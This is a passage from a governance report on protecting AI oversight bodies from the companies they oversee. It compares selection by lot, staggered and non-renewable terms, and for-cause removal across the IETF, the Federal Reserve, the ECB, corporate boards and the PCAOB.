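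The charter of Meta's Oversight Board lets trustees remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. This protects a member who rules against Meta, at least during a three-year term. Meta can influence the board more easily through funding. It promised another $150 million in 2022, but the board will need more in a few years and has some reason to stay on good terms with its only likely funder. Meta's trustees also owe their positions to the company, whereas the IFRS Foundation's trustees are vetted by public authorities and no single company appoints them. Meta's trustees therefore protect individual members from the company more than they protect the board as a whole.

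### A committee drawn by lot chooses

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. Most of its participants work for companies with a commercial interest in those standards. A nominating committee selects people for two of the IETF's leading bodies, the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves standards, and the Internet Architecture Board. The committee's voting members are drawn at random each year. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (RFC 8713; Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, 2020) sets out the procedure.

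Volunteers for the committee must show some commitment to the organisation. Since Duke (2023), in *Nominating Committee Eligibility*, revised the criteria, they can qualify in any of three ways:

- attending three of the last five meetings, in person or online;
- serving as chair or secretary of a working group within the past three years;
- writing or editing at least two of the IETF's published documents within the past five years.

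Members of the bodies that the committee helps fill cannot volunteer for the committee, and committee members cannot be candidates for the seats they are filling.

The committee's chair publishes the list of volunteers and says in advance where the random numbers for the draw will come from. In July 2026 the list had 168 names, and the numbers came from four lotteries in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Australia. A fixed formula turned the winning numbers into an ordered list of volunteers, so anyone could repeat the calculation, and the chair could not have influenced the result without rigging a lottery.

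No more than two voting members may have the same main employer. IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) shows that five of the first 13 people drawn in 2026 listed Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, or one of its subsidiaries. The chair seated two and skipped the other three. Without the limit, the first ten people drawn would have been seated, including four from Huawei. Seven of the ten members must take part in a vote on candidates, so those four could have prevented any selection by staying away together. The limit only works if the chair treats subsidiaries as one employer and volunteers are honest about whom they work for, which the IETF does not routinely check.

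The ten members gather comments on the nominees, interview them and propose one candidate for each open seat. Another body then confirms or rejects each candidate. The Internet Architecture Board reviews candidates for the steering group, and the trustees of the Internet Society, a related nonprofit, review candidates for the Internet Architecture Board. If the confirming body rejects a candidate, the committee must find another. When a seat falls vacant mid-term, a candidate is assumed confirmed unless the confirming body rejects them within two weeks, so it cannot keep the seat empty by staying silent.

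A company could try to win places by flooding the pool with volunteers. Duke calculated that, against 300 legitimate volunteers and with no limit per employer, a company would need 365 volunteers for an even chance of winning six of the ten places. With the limit, three companies working together would need 771 between them. The 2026 pool was much smaller than 300, so fewer would have been enough. Online attendance has also made it easier for companies to supply volunteers. A company once had to send each volunteer on three trips, but each can now qualify by logging in three times over at least eight months. Duke replies that hundreds of unfamiliar names would arouse suspicion well before the draw.

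A company would normally have to capture the committee in two annual draws to choose a majority of either the steering group or the Internet Architecture Board, because only about half the seats on each come up each year. The committee's candidates would also still need confirmation.

The people already in charge have more ordinary ways to influence the choice. Both bodies describe the expertise they want in new members and send liaisons, who join the committee's discussions but do not vote on candidates. The president of the Internet Society appoints the committee's non-voting chair, who sets the voting procedure. If a dispute about the process reaches the president, he or she either appoints an arbiter or acts as one, and the arbiter's decision is final. Random selection limits this influence, but someone still has to run the draw and the meetings.

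### Recall by petition

The IETF has a procedure for removing leaders before their terms end. At least 20 people eligible for the nominating committee, no more than two from the same employer, must sign a petition that gives their reasons. The president of the Internet Society then has to appoint a chair for a recall committee and may not judge the merits of the petition. The other members come from a new random draw that excludes the petitioners and the person they want to remove. The committee must let that person respond in writing and must consult others. Removal requires the votes of three-quarters of the members who vote, which is eight if all ten do.

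This procedure gives the power to accuse a member and the power to decide the case to separate groups, neither of which made the original appointment. The grounds for removal are open, so a recall committee could remove someone for poor judgement as well as misconduct. Three members out of ten can block a removal, so members are unlikely to lose their seats just for an unpopular decision.

A single person could once start a recall in the IETF, but fears of frivolous attempts led it to require a petition with 20 signatures (Moonesamy and Klensin, 2019, *Revision of the Recall Initiation Model*). Moonesamy and Klensin thought this was now too many and proposed ten. They also noted that members of the IETF's two leading bodies could not sign, although those members were the most likely to see a colleague's failings first. Their draft expired without becoming a rule.

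The recall procedure was used in an easy case in November 2012, when petitioners sought to remove a trustee who, they said, had been absent for more than three months and had either refused or been unable to resign. After someone challenged one signatory's eligibility, the organiser added two more names. He then asked people to stop signing, because each signature reduced the number of people who could sit on the recall committee. St.Amour (2012), the Internet Society's president, accepted the petition and promised to appoint a chair. The trustee resigned, and the IETF nominating committee was soon asking for comments on six possible successors. The petition may have hastened his departure, but we can learn little from it about how a recall would go against someone determined to stay.

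### Is self-perpetuation the safest method?

Self-perpetuation gives the overseen party no vote as long as that party holds no seats. The lack of a vote is a common argument for the method, but it is useful only if the first members were independent. A founder who appoints five friends to a self-perpetuating trust will probably get friends of those friends ten years later, and nobody will be entitled to intervene. The IFRS Foundation's process for choosing trustees is less exposed to this problem because public authorities review each new group.

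The company's consultation rights also have to be weak. A company that can veto a successor in effect confirms appointments. If it can only comment, the members' independence matters more than the wording of the right, because they can ignore the advice. A duty to publish the company's comments would help outsiders see whether it was advising or in effect vetoing, although it might also deter candidates who do not want a public argument about their suitability.

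Even when both conditions hold, letting members choose their successors blocks outside correction as well as interference. Sitting members may choose people who share their blind spots, and an outsider who notices cannot nominate a rival candidate or start a recall. The IETF's yearly draw gives people with no stake in past appointments a chance to reconsider them, and the Monitoring Board can at least stop the IFRS Foundation's trustees from renewing one another without review. But an overseen party might exploit either arrangement. A government may abuse its seat on the Monitoring Board, and a large employer may fill the IETF's volunteer pool with its employees.

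Selection by lot looks like the best compromise, but AI oversight lacks the IETF's large pool of experienced people from many different employers. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI models work for the few companies that build them or depend on those companies for money or access. A random draw from that pool would still produce a committee with close ties to the companies being overseen. Allowing at most two committee members per employer and counting major funding as employment would help. Excluding the companies' staff entirely would make the committee more independent but leave it with less direct knowledge of the work that the new members would have to judge.

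## Length, staggering and renewal of terms

A party that controls appointments to the body overseeing it can reconstitute that body without dismissing anyone, by waiting for members' terms to end. How long it must wait depends on the number of seats, the length of the terms and whether they end together or one at a time. A long term is useful only if nobody can dismiss the member before it ends.

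### How long it takes to replace a majority

Suppose a body has n seats, every member serves T years, and the terms are evenly staggered, so one seat falls vacant every T/n years. An appointer who starts with no allies on the body must fill m seats to get a majority. If a term ends on the appointer's first day in office, this takes (m − 1)T/n years, because the first seat can be filled at once. If the appointer has just missed a vacancy, it takes mT/n years.

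The Federal Reserve Board has seven governors with 14-year terms, so one term ends every two years. Four governors make a majority, and it takes between six and eight years for four terms to end. The terms end on 31 January of even-numbered years, while presidents take office on 20 January of odd-numbered years. A president with no allies on the board would therefore get a fourth vacancy just over seven years after taking office, late in a second term.

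On a five-seat body with evenly staggered one-year terms, a seat opens every 2.4 months, and replacing a majority of three takes between 4.8 and 7.2 months. If all five terms end on the same day, the wait can be up to a year, but the whole body can change at once. The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms, so their protection has to come mainly from who fills the seats.

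Each ally already in office reduces m by one. The formula also assumes that the appointing power can fill every vacancy immediately and that new members will do what it wants.

Staggering requires giving the first members terms of different lengths. The Federal Reserve's first five appointed members, for instance, had terms of two, four, six, eight and ten years.

### How long governors actually stay

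The Federal Reserve describes its governors' staggered 14-year terms as insulation from day-to-day political pressure. Leubsdorf (2025) calculated in *Federal Reserve Board*, a report for the US Congress, that governors since 1936 have served an average of 6.9 years, with a median of 5.3. Some resigned, and others joined partway through a predecessor's term.

With the mean of 6.9 years in place of 14, the formula gives a wait of about three to four years, so a president can expect to choose a majority in roughly one four-year term instead of two. The mean is the right figure to use because it determines how many vacancies arise over a long period. The wait is only an average, since vacancies come at irregular intervals and governors can time their departures to suit a president they like.

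Resignations can let a president appoint a majority of the Federal Reserve Board much sooner than its staggered terms alone would. Gerald Ford became president in August 1974, and by mid-February 1976 four of the seven governors were his appointees, according to the dates in the Federal Reserve's *Board of Governors Members, 1914-Present*. Three of those four seats opened because governors resigned. Jimmy Carter appointed six governors in four years, and Donald Trump (in his first term) and Joe Biden appointed four each. If every governor had served a full term, each of these three presidents would have filled about two seats.

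Early departures also weaken the rule against reappointment. Under section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act, a governor who has served a full 14-year term cannot be reappointed. Someone who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the old term, which keeps the terms staggered, but can then be reappointed for a full one. Jerome Powell, Michelle Bowman and Lisa Cook all received full terms this way. A governor in the last two years of someone else's term has much the same reason to please the president as a member with a short renewable term.

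### The chair's separate term

The Federal Reserve's chair serves a four-year term as chair and a much longer one as governor. A president can therefore usually choose the chair, who runs the institution day to day, long before choosing a majority of the board. The chair has only one of the board's seven votes. But the president can renew the chair's appointment, so a chair who wants to stay has a reason to avoid conflict with the president.

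The chair of the Federal Reserve has separate terms as chair and as governor, so a president who replaces the chair doesn't necessarily gain a seat on the board. Jerome Powell stopped being chair in May 2026 but stayed on as a governor, with a term that runs until January 2028. His successor as chair, Kevin Warsh, took the seat that Stephen Miran, another Trump appointee, had just given up, so Trump had still chosen three of the seven governors.

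If Powell had left the board when he stopped being chair, as his recent predecessors did, Trump could have nominated a fourth governor while his party still controlled the Senate. Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, expects the incoming Democratic Senate to block nominees it considers too close to the administration. He adds that this may make Powell and two other governors more comfortable leaving early, because they would have less reason to fear who would replace them.

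### Holdover and acting members

A holdover rule lets members stay after their terms end until a successor takes office. Federal Reserve governors have this right, and Governor Miran, whose term expired on 31 January 2026, stayed until 21 May. If the Senate rejects a nominee for an expired seat, the old governor can remain, so a deadlock does not empty the board.

The statute of the European Central Bank (ECB) has no rule that keeps executive board members in office until they are replaced. José Manuel González-Páramo's term expired on 31 May 2012, as the European Council (2012) noted when it appointed Yves Mersch to replace him that November. Mersch took office on 15 December, so the seat was empty for six and a half months.

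Holding over makes a member less secure, however, because the president can put off nominating a successor while he or she likes the member's votes and can send a name to the Senate at any time if that changes. This may make the member more cautious just when the body needs a firm vote. A time limit on holding over would reduce this problem but bring back the risk of an empty seat.

An acting member fills a seat temporarily without the normal appointment process. If the overseen party can choose acting members, it can avoid confirmation for as long as it names no permanent member. Leubsdorf notes that the president may not appoint Federal Reserve governors on an acting basis. The Federal Reserve Act allows temporary appointments while the Senate is in recess, but they expire when its next session ends.

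### The European Central Bank's eight-year terms

The six members of the European Central Bank's executive board run the bank and vote on interest rates along with the heads of the national central banks. The European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016) gives the board members eight-year terms that cannot be renewed.

Federal Reserve governors have far longer official terms than members of the ECB's Executive Board, but the two groups have served for about the same time. The ECB's *Executive Board members’ terms of office* lists 14 completed terms that began after the founding members took office in 1998. They lasted 6.8 years on average, and nine ran the full eight years.

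| | Federal Reserve Board | ECB executive board |
|---|---|---|
| Seats (majority) | 7 (4) | 6 (4) |
| Term in law | 14 years | 8 years |
| Wait for a majority with full, evenly staggered terms | 6 to 8 years | 4 to 5.3 years |
| Average actual service | 6.9 years | 6.8 years |
| Wait at that average | 3.0 to 3.9 years | 3.4 to 4.5 years |

The ECB's terms are bunched. Each new member gets a full eight-year term, whenever the seat opens, so a cluster of departures tends to repeat eight years later. Two members resigned at the end of 2011, and four of the six seats changed hands in the seven months to January 2012. Four changed hands again in the seven months to January 2020, three of them because terms from the first cluster had run out. The Federal Reserve avoids this by appointing replacements only for the unexpired part of the term.

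Another cluster of departures is due in 2027. McHugh (2026), in *European Central Bank head resigns, allowing EU leaders to choose successor*, reports that Isabel Schnabel will leave on 3 January and the bank's president, Christine Lagarde, on 7 February, nine months early. Philip Lane's term ends on 31 May. Half the board will therefore change within five months, and if the successors serve full terms, all three seats will open again in 2035.

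Lagarde said she wanted to be free to speak on subjects other than monetary policy. Many observers had expected her to leave early so that leaders could choose her successor while Emmanuel Macron was still president of France, before an election that the right-wing candidate Marine Le Pen might win. If that was a motive, her early departure protects the bank from a possibly hostile government, but it also denies the next French government a say in who leads the bank for eight years. Members of an oversight body who time their exits this way are choosing who appoints their successors.

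No single government can exploit a cluster of vacancies at the ECB. Appointments need the support of at least 16 of the 21 euro countries, representing 65% of the euro area's population, according to the Council of the EU. The executive board also has only six of the 21 votes on interest rates, so even an entirely new board would be in the minority.

Governments can still press a member to leave. In 2011 France and Italy wanted Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, an Italian member of the European Central Bank's executive board, to resign because another Italian was about to become president and France would have no seat. The bank replied, according to the financial news service MNI, that the treaty itself sets the term at eight years. Bini Smaghi's fixed term gave him the right to refuse, but he left at the end of that year, 17 months early, and a French official joined the board the next day.

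### What non-renewable terms buy

A member who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. The United States blocked Seung Wha Chang's second term on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, citing decisions it considered wrong. According to Good Authority, a politics site, the other six members objected in writing to tying reappointment to particular rulings. The refusal was also a warning to the members who still needed American support.

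The European Court of Human Rights removed this incentive in 2010, when it replaced judges' renewable terms with single nine-year ones. Each member state nominates a judge. *Judicial independence and impartiality* (Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy, 2023) found that after the change judges wrote more separate opinions, more often criticised the states that had nominated them, and less often defended those states. Studying one court avoids comparing different institutions, although other reforms to the court took effect at the same time.

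Evidence from the EU's Court of Justice, whose judges can be reappointed, is more mixed. *Shaping the Bench* (2025) finds that governments consider judges' ideology when deciding whether to reappoint them, even though the judges vote in secret. But most judges keep their seats, partly because governments want influential judges and rely indirectly on the assessments of a judge's colleagues. The paper concludes that renewable terms do not weaken independence as much as people believe. That conclusion seems too generous to renewable terms, since removing judges for their ideology is one of the harms that non-renewable terms are meant to prevent.

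A single term does not remove every reason to please a government. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly warned that states may still have leverage over human rights judges who will need a job after their term, and some former judges have struggled to find suitable work. For an AI oversight body, the equivalent risk is that a member will hope to work for the company later. The Federal Reserve Act bars former governors from working at member banks for two years after they leave, but exempts those who served a full term.

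Non-renewable terms also have drawbacks. The appointing power cannot keep a good member or use the prospect of reappointment to motivate a lazy one, and a poor member stays longer when terms are longer. A single term of six to eight years seems a reasonable compromise for a small body, provided that replacements serve only the rest of the term they take over. The rule should apply only to future appointments, because a new limit on sitting members can in effect dismiss them, as it did when Ben & Jerry's owner imposed one on the company's independent directors.

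### Staggered corporate boards

Many listed companies stagger their directors' terms, and Anthropic plans to do the same. The usual arrangement divides the directors into three classes with three-year terms, and shareholders elect one class a year. If each class counts as one seat in the formula (n = 3, T = 3, m = 2), replacing a majority takes one to two years.

The delay matters most in a hostile takeover, when a bidder tries to buy a company against its directors' wishes. The directors can adopt a "poison pill", which lets other shareholders buy new shares cheaply if the bidder's stake passes a set level. This makes the takeover prohibitively expensive unless the directors cancel the pill. The bidder therefore has to replace the directors first, and with a staggered board that means winning two annual elections while keeping its offer open and financed.

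In *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002) studied hostile bids from the late 1990s. They counted a staggered board as effective only if shareholders could not bypass it by dismissing directors without cause or adding seats. Of the targets with effective staggered boards, 61% stayed independent, compared with 34% of other targets, and no bidder took control of such a board by winning elections.

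Researchers disagree about whether staggered boards are good for companies. *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (Bebchuk and Cohen, 2005) found that companies with staggered boards had lower market values relative to their assets, but weaker companies may be more likely to stagger their boards in the first place. *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2017) followed companies as they adopted or dropped staggered boards and found no evidence of harm on average. Staggered boards were associated with higher value at companies that invested heavily in innovation or depended on long-term commitments from employees, customers and suppliers. *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (Amihud, Schmid and Solomon, 2018) found no significant average effect and concluded that staggering helps some companies and hurts others.

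The third study's conclusion seems the most plausible, because a staggered board protects good and bad directors alike. All this research measures value to shareholders, so it provides little evidence about whether staggering would make directors more willing to delay an unsafe AI model. The finding about innovative companies at least suggests that staggering would not necessarily cost an AI developer much money.

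The takeover battle for Airgas, an American gas supplier, shows that winning board seats may not be enough to gain control. Its rival Air Products won three seats in September 2010 and tried to bring the next election forward to January. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that this would cut the remaining directors' terms too short. The three new directors then studied the bid and joined the rest of the board in rejecting the price as too low. Air Products gave up in February 2011, and five years later another company bought Airgas for about twice as much per share.

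## Removal for cause and who decides what counts as cause

A for-cause clause is supposed to stop the appointing power from ending a member's term early, but clauses with nearly the same wording can protect members very differently. Much depends on who decides whether cause exists and what happens to the member's seat before that decision.

### The parts of a removal clause

The law on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lists specific failings that justify removal, such as neglect of duty, whereas the Federal Reserve Act gives only the phrase "for cause", which leaves more room for dispute. Neither law settles whether a member can lose office over something that happened before the appointment or over private conduct unrelated to the job.

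Removal for cause requires someone to make the accusation and someone to decide whether it is true and serious enough. Notice means telling the member the charge and the evidence. A hearing, in person or in writing, lets the member answer before the decision. Both take time and produce a record that an outsider can check later.

The clause should also settle whether the member keeps the seat while the case is pending. Suppose a five-member safety committee is about to vote three to two against releasing an AI model. If the chief executive can suspend one of the three over an alleged leak and name a temporary replacement who favors release, the committee will approve it three to two. Even if the allegation later turns out to be false, the model will already be in use.

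Finally, protection against removal depends on what a court can order after an unlawful dismissal. If it can only award lost salary, the overseen party can still remove a member by paying a few years' salary, but the power to reinstate the member makes such a dismissal largely pointless.

A for-cause removal clause is weak if the overseen party can both allege the cause and judge it, because that party can then decide what counts as cause. Court review helps only if the judges examine the evidence and the seriousness of the charge. Checking only that the removal letter states a reason doesn't help, because the overseen party can always give one.

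### The allegation against Lisa Cook

The dispute over Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038, has tested nearly all of these parts. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the dispute began on 20 August 2025, when William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the board, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later, President Trump posted "Cook must resign, now!!!"

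Five days after Pulte's post, Trump sent Cook a letter dismissing her. He wrote that he had "reason to believe" she might have made false statements, and that her conduct showed at least "gross negligence". A political ally had made the accusation, and Trump accepted it without asking for her side. *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (Rugaber, 2026) notes that Trump had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, that Cook denies the accusation and that prosecutors have not charged her.

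Cook sued. On 9 September a federal judge barred her removal because "cause" covered only conduct in office and because she had received no hearing. An appeals court left that order in force six days later. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the judge's order, but in *Trump v. Cook* (2025), issued on 1 October, the Court put off deciding until it had heard argument in January. Cook therefore kept her seat and her vote on interest rates for the ten months between the dismissal letter and the ruling.

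Other dismissed officials had to stay out of office while their cases continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) compares the interim orders. The Supreme Court let Trump keep Gwynne Wilcox off the National Labor Relations Board and Cathy Harris off a board that hears civil servants' appeals. It reasoned that the government risked more harm from a removed officer continuing to use executive power than the officer risked from temporarily losing the job. It also let him keep Rebecca Slaughter off the FTC, without giving written reasons. For an oversight body, these early orders can matter more than the final judgment because the body keeps making decisions without the missing member.

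### What the Supreme Court decided about cause

The Court ruled for Cook by five votes to four on 29 June 2026. The government had argued that no court could review a president's finding of cause. Even if one could, it argued, any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough, and either way a judge could not keep Cook in office during the lawsuit. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that accepting any one of these arguments would in effect turn the protection into at-will employment. Anyone drafting a removal clause can check it against all three, since leaving room for any one of them would defeat the clause's protection.

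The Supreme Court set "a substantial threshold" for cause but did not define it precisely. Judges should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. They should also ask whether it shows that the person is unfit for the post or whether the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement. The Court rejected Cook's proposal to limit cause to poor performance in office or ineligibility for it.

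The Court decided the case on procedural grounds. An officer who has a fixed term and can be removed only for cause must receive notice and a chance to respond before dismissal, under a rule that the Court traced to a 1901 decision. At a minimum, Cook should have received some explanation of the evidence, a way to reply and a deadline. The exchange could be entirely in writing, but a social media post telling her to resign did not meet these requirements.

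The Court did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, or whether a false statement on a mortgage form before taking office would justify removing her. It also said in a footnote that the president could try again.

The dissenters disagreed about why the ruling was wrong. Clarence Thomas thought that the Act required only "a cause" and that the mortgage allegation met that test. Samuel Alito and Amy Coney Barrett mainly objected that the majority had settled hard questions before the lower courts had developed them. That objection has some merit, since the majority wrote at length about a standard it did not apply to any facts.

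### The second attempt

The White House tried again five weeks later. Mena and English reported for CNN that a letter of 5 August gave Cook 21 days to answer the mortgage allegations in writing. Michigan Public's *Trump renews push to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) quotes the letter's fallback argument that, even without a felony, her "gross negligence" in financial transactions cast doubt on her competence and trustworthiness. This wording suits the Court's test because it links a private mortgage to Cook's work helping to supervise banks. Her lawyer replied that "an inadvertent oversight is not fraudulent or criminal" and that no legal cause existed, Roland reports in *Lawyer for US Fed's Cook says allegations against her 'untried and unproven'* (2026).

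In October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" to recommend whether there was cause to fire Cook. The Court had mentioned a committee of that name under President Taft, but only as an example of more formality than the law requires. Trump's committee consisted of Kevin Hassett, his top economic adviser, and two Trump appointees, the labor secretary and the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. As Rugaber reports, Cook's lawyer pointed out that Hassett had already said publicly that the president had cause to fire her.

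PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that Trump's memo set a hearing for 5 November that Cook "shall" attend. Her lawyer replied that she would be in Europe on official business. The administration then chose 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). She declined that date too, on 17 November. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) quotes her lawyer calling the committee "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision". Cook was still a governor at the start of December.

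The ruling gives Cook a right to a hearing but leaves largely open who should conduct it. A president can apparently appoint his own advisers to hear a governor's case and then dismiss her anyway. Cook's main protection is the court case that would follow, in which judges could consider whether the charge was serious and whether to keep her in office during the case. Refusing to appear at the hearing could hurt her in court. The committee has said it may draw "adverse inferences" from her absence, and the Court described its own review as deferential, so a one-sided record could still influence the judges. Her written reply in August reduces that risk by putting her answer on file.

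The IETF's recall committees, which it draws by lot without the petitioners, keep the accuser from choosing the judges.

### Latvia and the European rule

In the euro area, an outside court can directly review a government's case against its central bank governor. The statute of the European System of Central Banks allows a national governor to be dismissed only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions for the job. The governor or the European Central Bank's Governing Council can take a dismissal to the EU Court of Justice within two months.

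A Latvian case tested the rule in February 2018, when the country's anti-corruption bureau detained Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of its central bank, on suspicion of soliciting a bribe. Two days later the bureau released him on bail but barred him from carrying out his duties. Latvia argued that the EU court had nothing to review, because the ban was a temporary measure in a criminal inquiry and he was still governor.

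The Court of Justice disagreed in *Rimšēvičs and ECB v Latvia*, decided on 26 February 2019. A government could use even a temporary ban to put pressure on a governor, so the judges treated the ban as a removal from office. They found too little evidence of serious misconduct in what Latvia had sent them and annulled the ban. The annulment was unusual because the Court can ordinarily only declare that a member state has broken EU law, and the state must then put things right.

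The remedy was strong but slow. Rimšēvičs was out of office for a year, although an interim order in July 2018 allowed him to name a substitute for the European Central Bank's meetings. He then returned and served until his term ended in December 2019. In December 2023 a Latvian court convicted him of bribery and sentenced him to six years in prison. He said he would appeal.

The EU judges ruled on whether Latvia had produced enough evidence for a removal, not on the governor's guilt, so his later conviction doesn't show that they were wrong. It does show a drawback of the protection, since a man whom a trial court later found guilty ran a central bank for ten months because the government had not proved its case in time. But without the protection, any government could have sidelined a governor by opening an investigation.

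The rule for the European Central Bank's own executive board separates appointment from removal more completely. Governments appoint the members, but only the bank's Governing Council or the executive board itself can ask for a member's removal, and the Court of Justice decides.

| | Federal Reserve governor | Euro-area national governor | ECB executive board member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | "Cause", with a substantial threshold | Serious misconduct, or no longer meeting the conditions of office | Same as for a national governor |
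| Who can start | The president | National authorities | The Governing Council or the executive board |
| Who decides | The president, after notice and a hearing | National authorities | EU Court of Justice |
| Who reviews | Federal courts | EU Court of Justice | No separate review |
| Seat meanwhile | Kept if a court orders it | Not guaranteed | Kept until the Court rules |

### Humphrey's Executor and Trump v. Slaughter

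Congress could not copy the European rule for most American regulators, because the Supreme Court now reads the Constitution as giving the president a right to dismiss them. For ninety years the main precedent protecting them from dismissal was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner, over policy. Humphrey died soon after, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court ruled for the estate, long after Roosevelt had obtained the vacancy he wanted.

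Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Court had said that presidents must be free to dismiss executive officers. It reconciled the two cases by describing the FTC's work as "quasi-judicial" and "quasi-legislative", which meant the commissioners used none of the president's power. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protections.

According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Trump told Slaughter and her fellow Democrat Alvaro Bedoya that he was dismissing them because their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The case was therefore about whether Congress could require cause at all, and the Court held that it could not on the same day it ruled in Cook. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. The majority regarded all of this as executive power and overruled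 whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

The ruling itself covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. As of late 2026, the Federal Reserve is the only confirmed exception. The Court justified this exception by comparing the Fed to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the early Congresses had kept largely free of presidential control. It left open whether the ruling applies to specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and it did not directly address lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint.

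In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule, and predicted "chaos" in the lower courts. NPR reported that she also accused the majority of turning the president's duty to execute the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws". Her question about monetary policy is hard to answer. The economic argument for an independent central bank is that politicians will trade long-term stability for short-term growth, and a similar argument applies to a politician who wants an AI product released before an election. However, the Court relied on history, and an AI regulator has no eighteenth-century precedent.

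### The democratic case for removal at will

The majority in *Slaughter* was also defending voters' control over agencies. An agency that can write binding rules and impose penalties has power over people who never voted for its members. In James Madison's account, which the Supreme Court quotes, officials should depend on the president, "and the President on the community". An election changes very little if voters choose a president who promised to change an agency's policy, but the agency's leaders can stay for years and refuse.

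Limits on removal also affect who can be blamed for a regulator's failures. Alexander Hamilton warned that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". A president who cannot dismiss a failing regulator can truthfully tell voters that someone else is at fault. The Court added that freedom from the president often means greater dependence on Congress, where committees control budgets and legislators can pressure officials in private. Regulators who lose a powerful supporter in the White House may also depend more on the industry they regulate.

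Secure tenure can also block stricter oversight. Suppose a president who favours light regulation appoints AI regulators to seven-year terms, and two years later voters elect a successor who has promised strict safety testing. Commissioners who sincerely think the tests unnecessary have committed no misconduct, so under a rule that protects them from removal they could block the policy for the new president's whole term. People who want secure tenure for safety-minded overseers need to accept that it would protect these commissioners equally well, even though a view about AI may be badly out of date after seven years.

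This argument is more persuasive for officials who set policy, such as how much risk the public should accept, than for those who establish facts, such as whether a particular model helped testers design a weapon. A president who dismisses an examiner for an unwelcome test result is not carrying out anything voters asked for, and voters may never learn why the examiner left. The rule in *Slaughter* does not distinguish between the two kinds of official, so an agency that both tests models and decides what is allowed would apparently fall under it as a whole.

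Removal at will by a president is much less dangerous than removal at will by the company under inspection. An AI developer that wants a regulator removed must persuade the president, and it may fail or face a rival developer lobbying the other way. This protection is weaker if the government is a major customer of the developer or is counting on the industry for its economic record.

### The audit regulator

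The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is probably the closest American model for an AI audit board. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. It is a nonprofit corporation with specialist staff and is funded by fees from companies and brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its five members to staggered five-year terms.

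Members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board originally had strong protection against removal. The SEC could dismiss a member only for wilfully breaking the law, wilfully abusing authority, or failing, without reasonable justification, to enforce the rules, and only after notice and a hearing. An advocacy group, the Free Enterprise Fund, challenged the arrangement together with a small Nevada audit firm that the board had criticised and was investigating.

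In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court objected to two layers of job protection. SEC commissioners could dismiss board members only for cause, and the Court assumed that the president could dismiss the commissioners only for cause. It held that this gave the president too little control over the board. By five votes to four, the Court struck down the board members' protection but left the board's other powers intact. The audit firm in the case failed to get the whole board abolished, but its lawsuit removed the job protection of the people overseeing it.

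In June 2021, under a new Democratic majority, the SEC dismissed William Duhnke, the chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and announced that it would seek candidates for all five board seats. The SEC's two Republican commissioners objected that the process was hasty. The SEC did not have to prove misconduct, and Duhnke had no realistic claim to reinstatement.

His successor, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, more than four years before her second term was due to end. Earlier that year the House of Representatives had passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian found this provision broke the rules for such bills. In January 2026 the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis, a former partner at the audit firm EY, as chair, along with three other new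 members, leaving only one sitting member in place.

Duhnke himself arrived with an entirely new board in early 2018, so three administrations in a row have installed their own chair. Changes of party control explain the timing well enough, so the pattern doesn't prove that audit firms arranged the changes. On paper, the board's staggered five-year terms should delay a new majority for two or three years, but they have done little to slow one. Since *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the SEC's commissioners at will too, so neither they nor the board members have secure tenure.

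### An AI regulator in the Commerce Department

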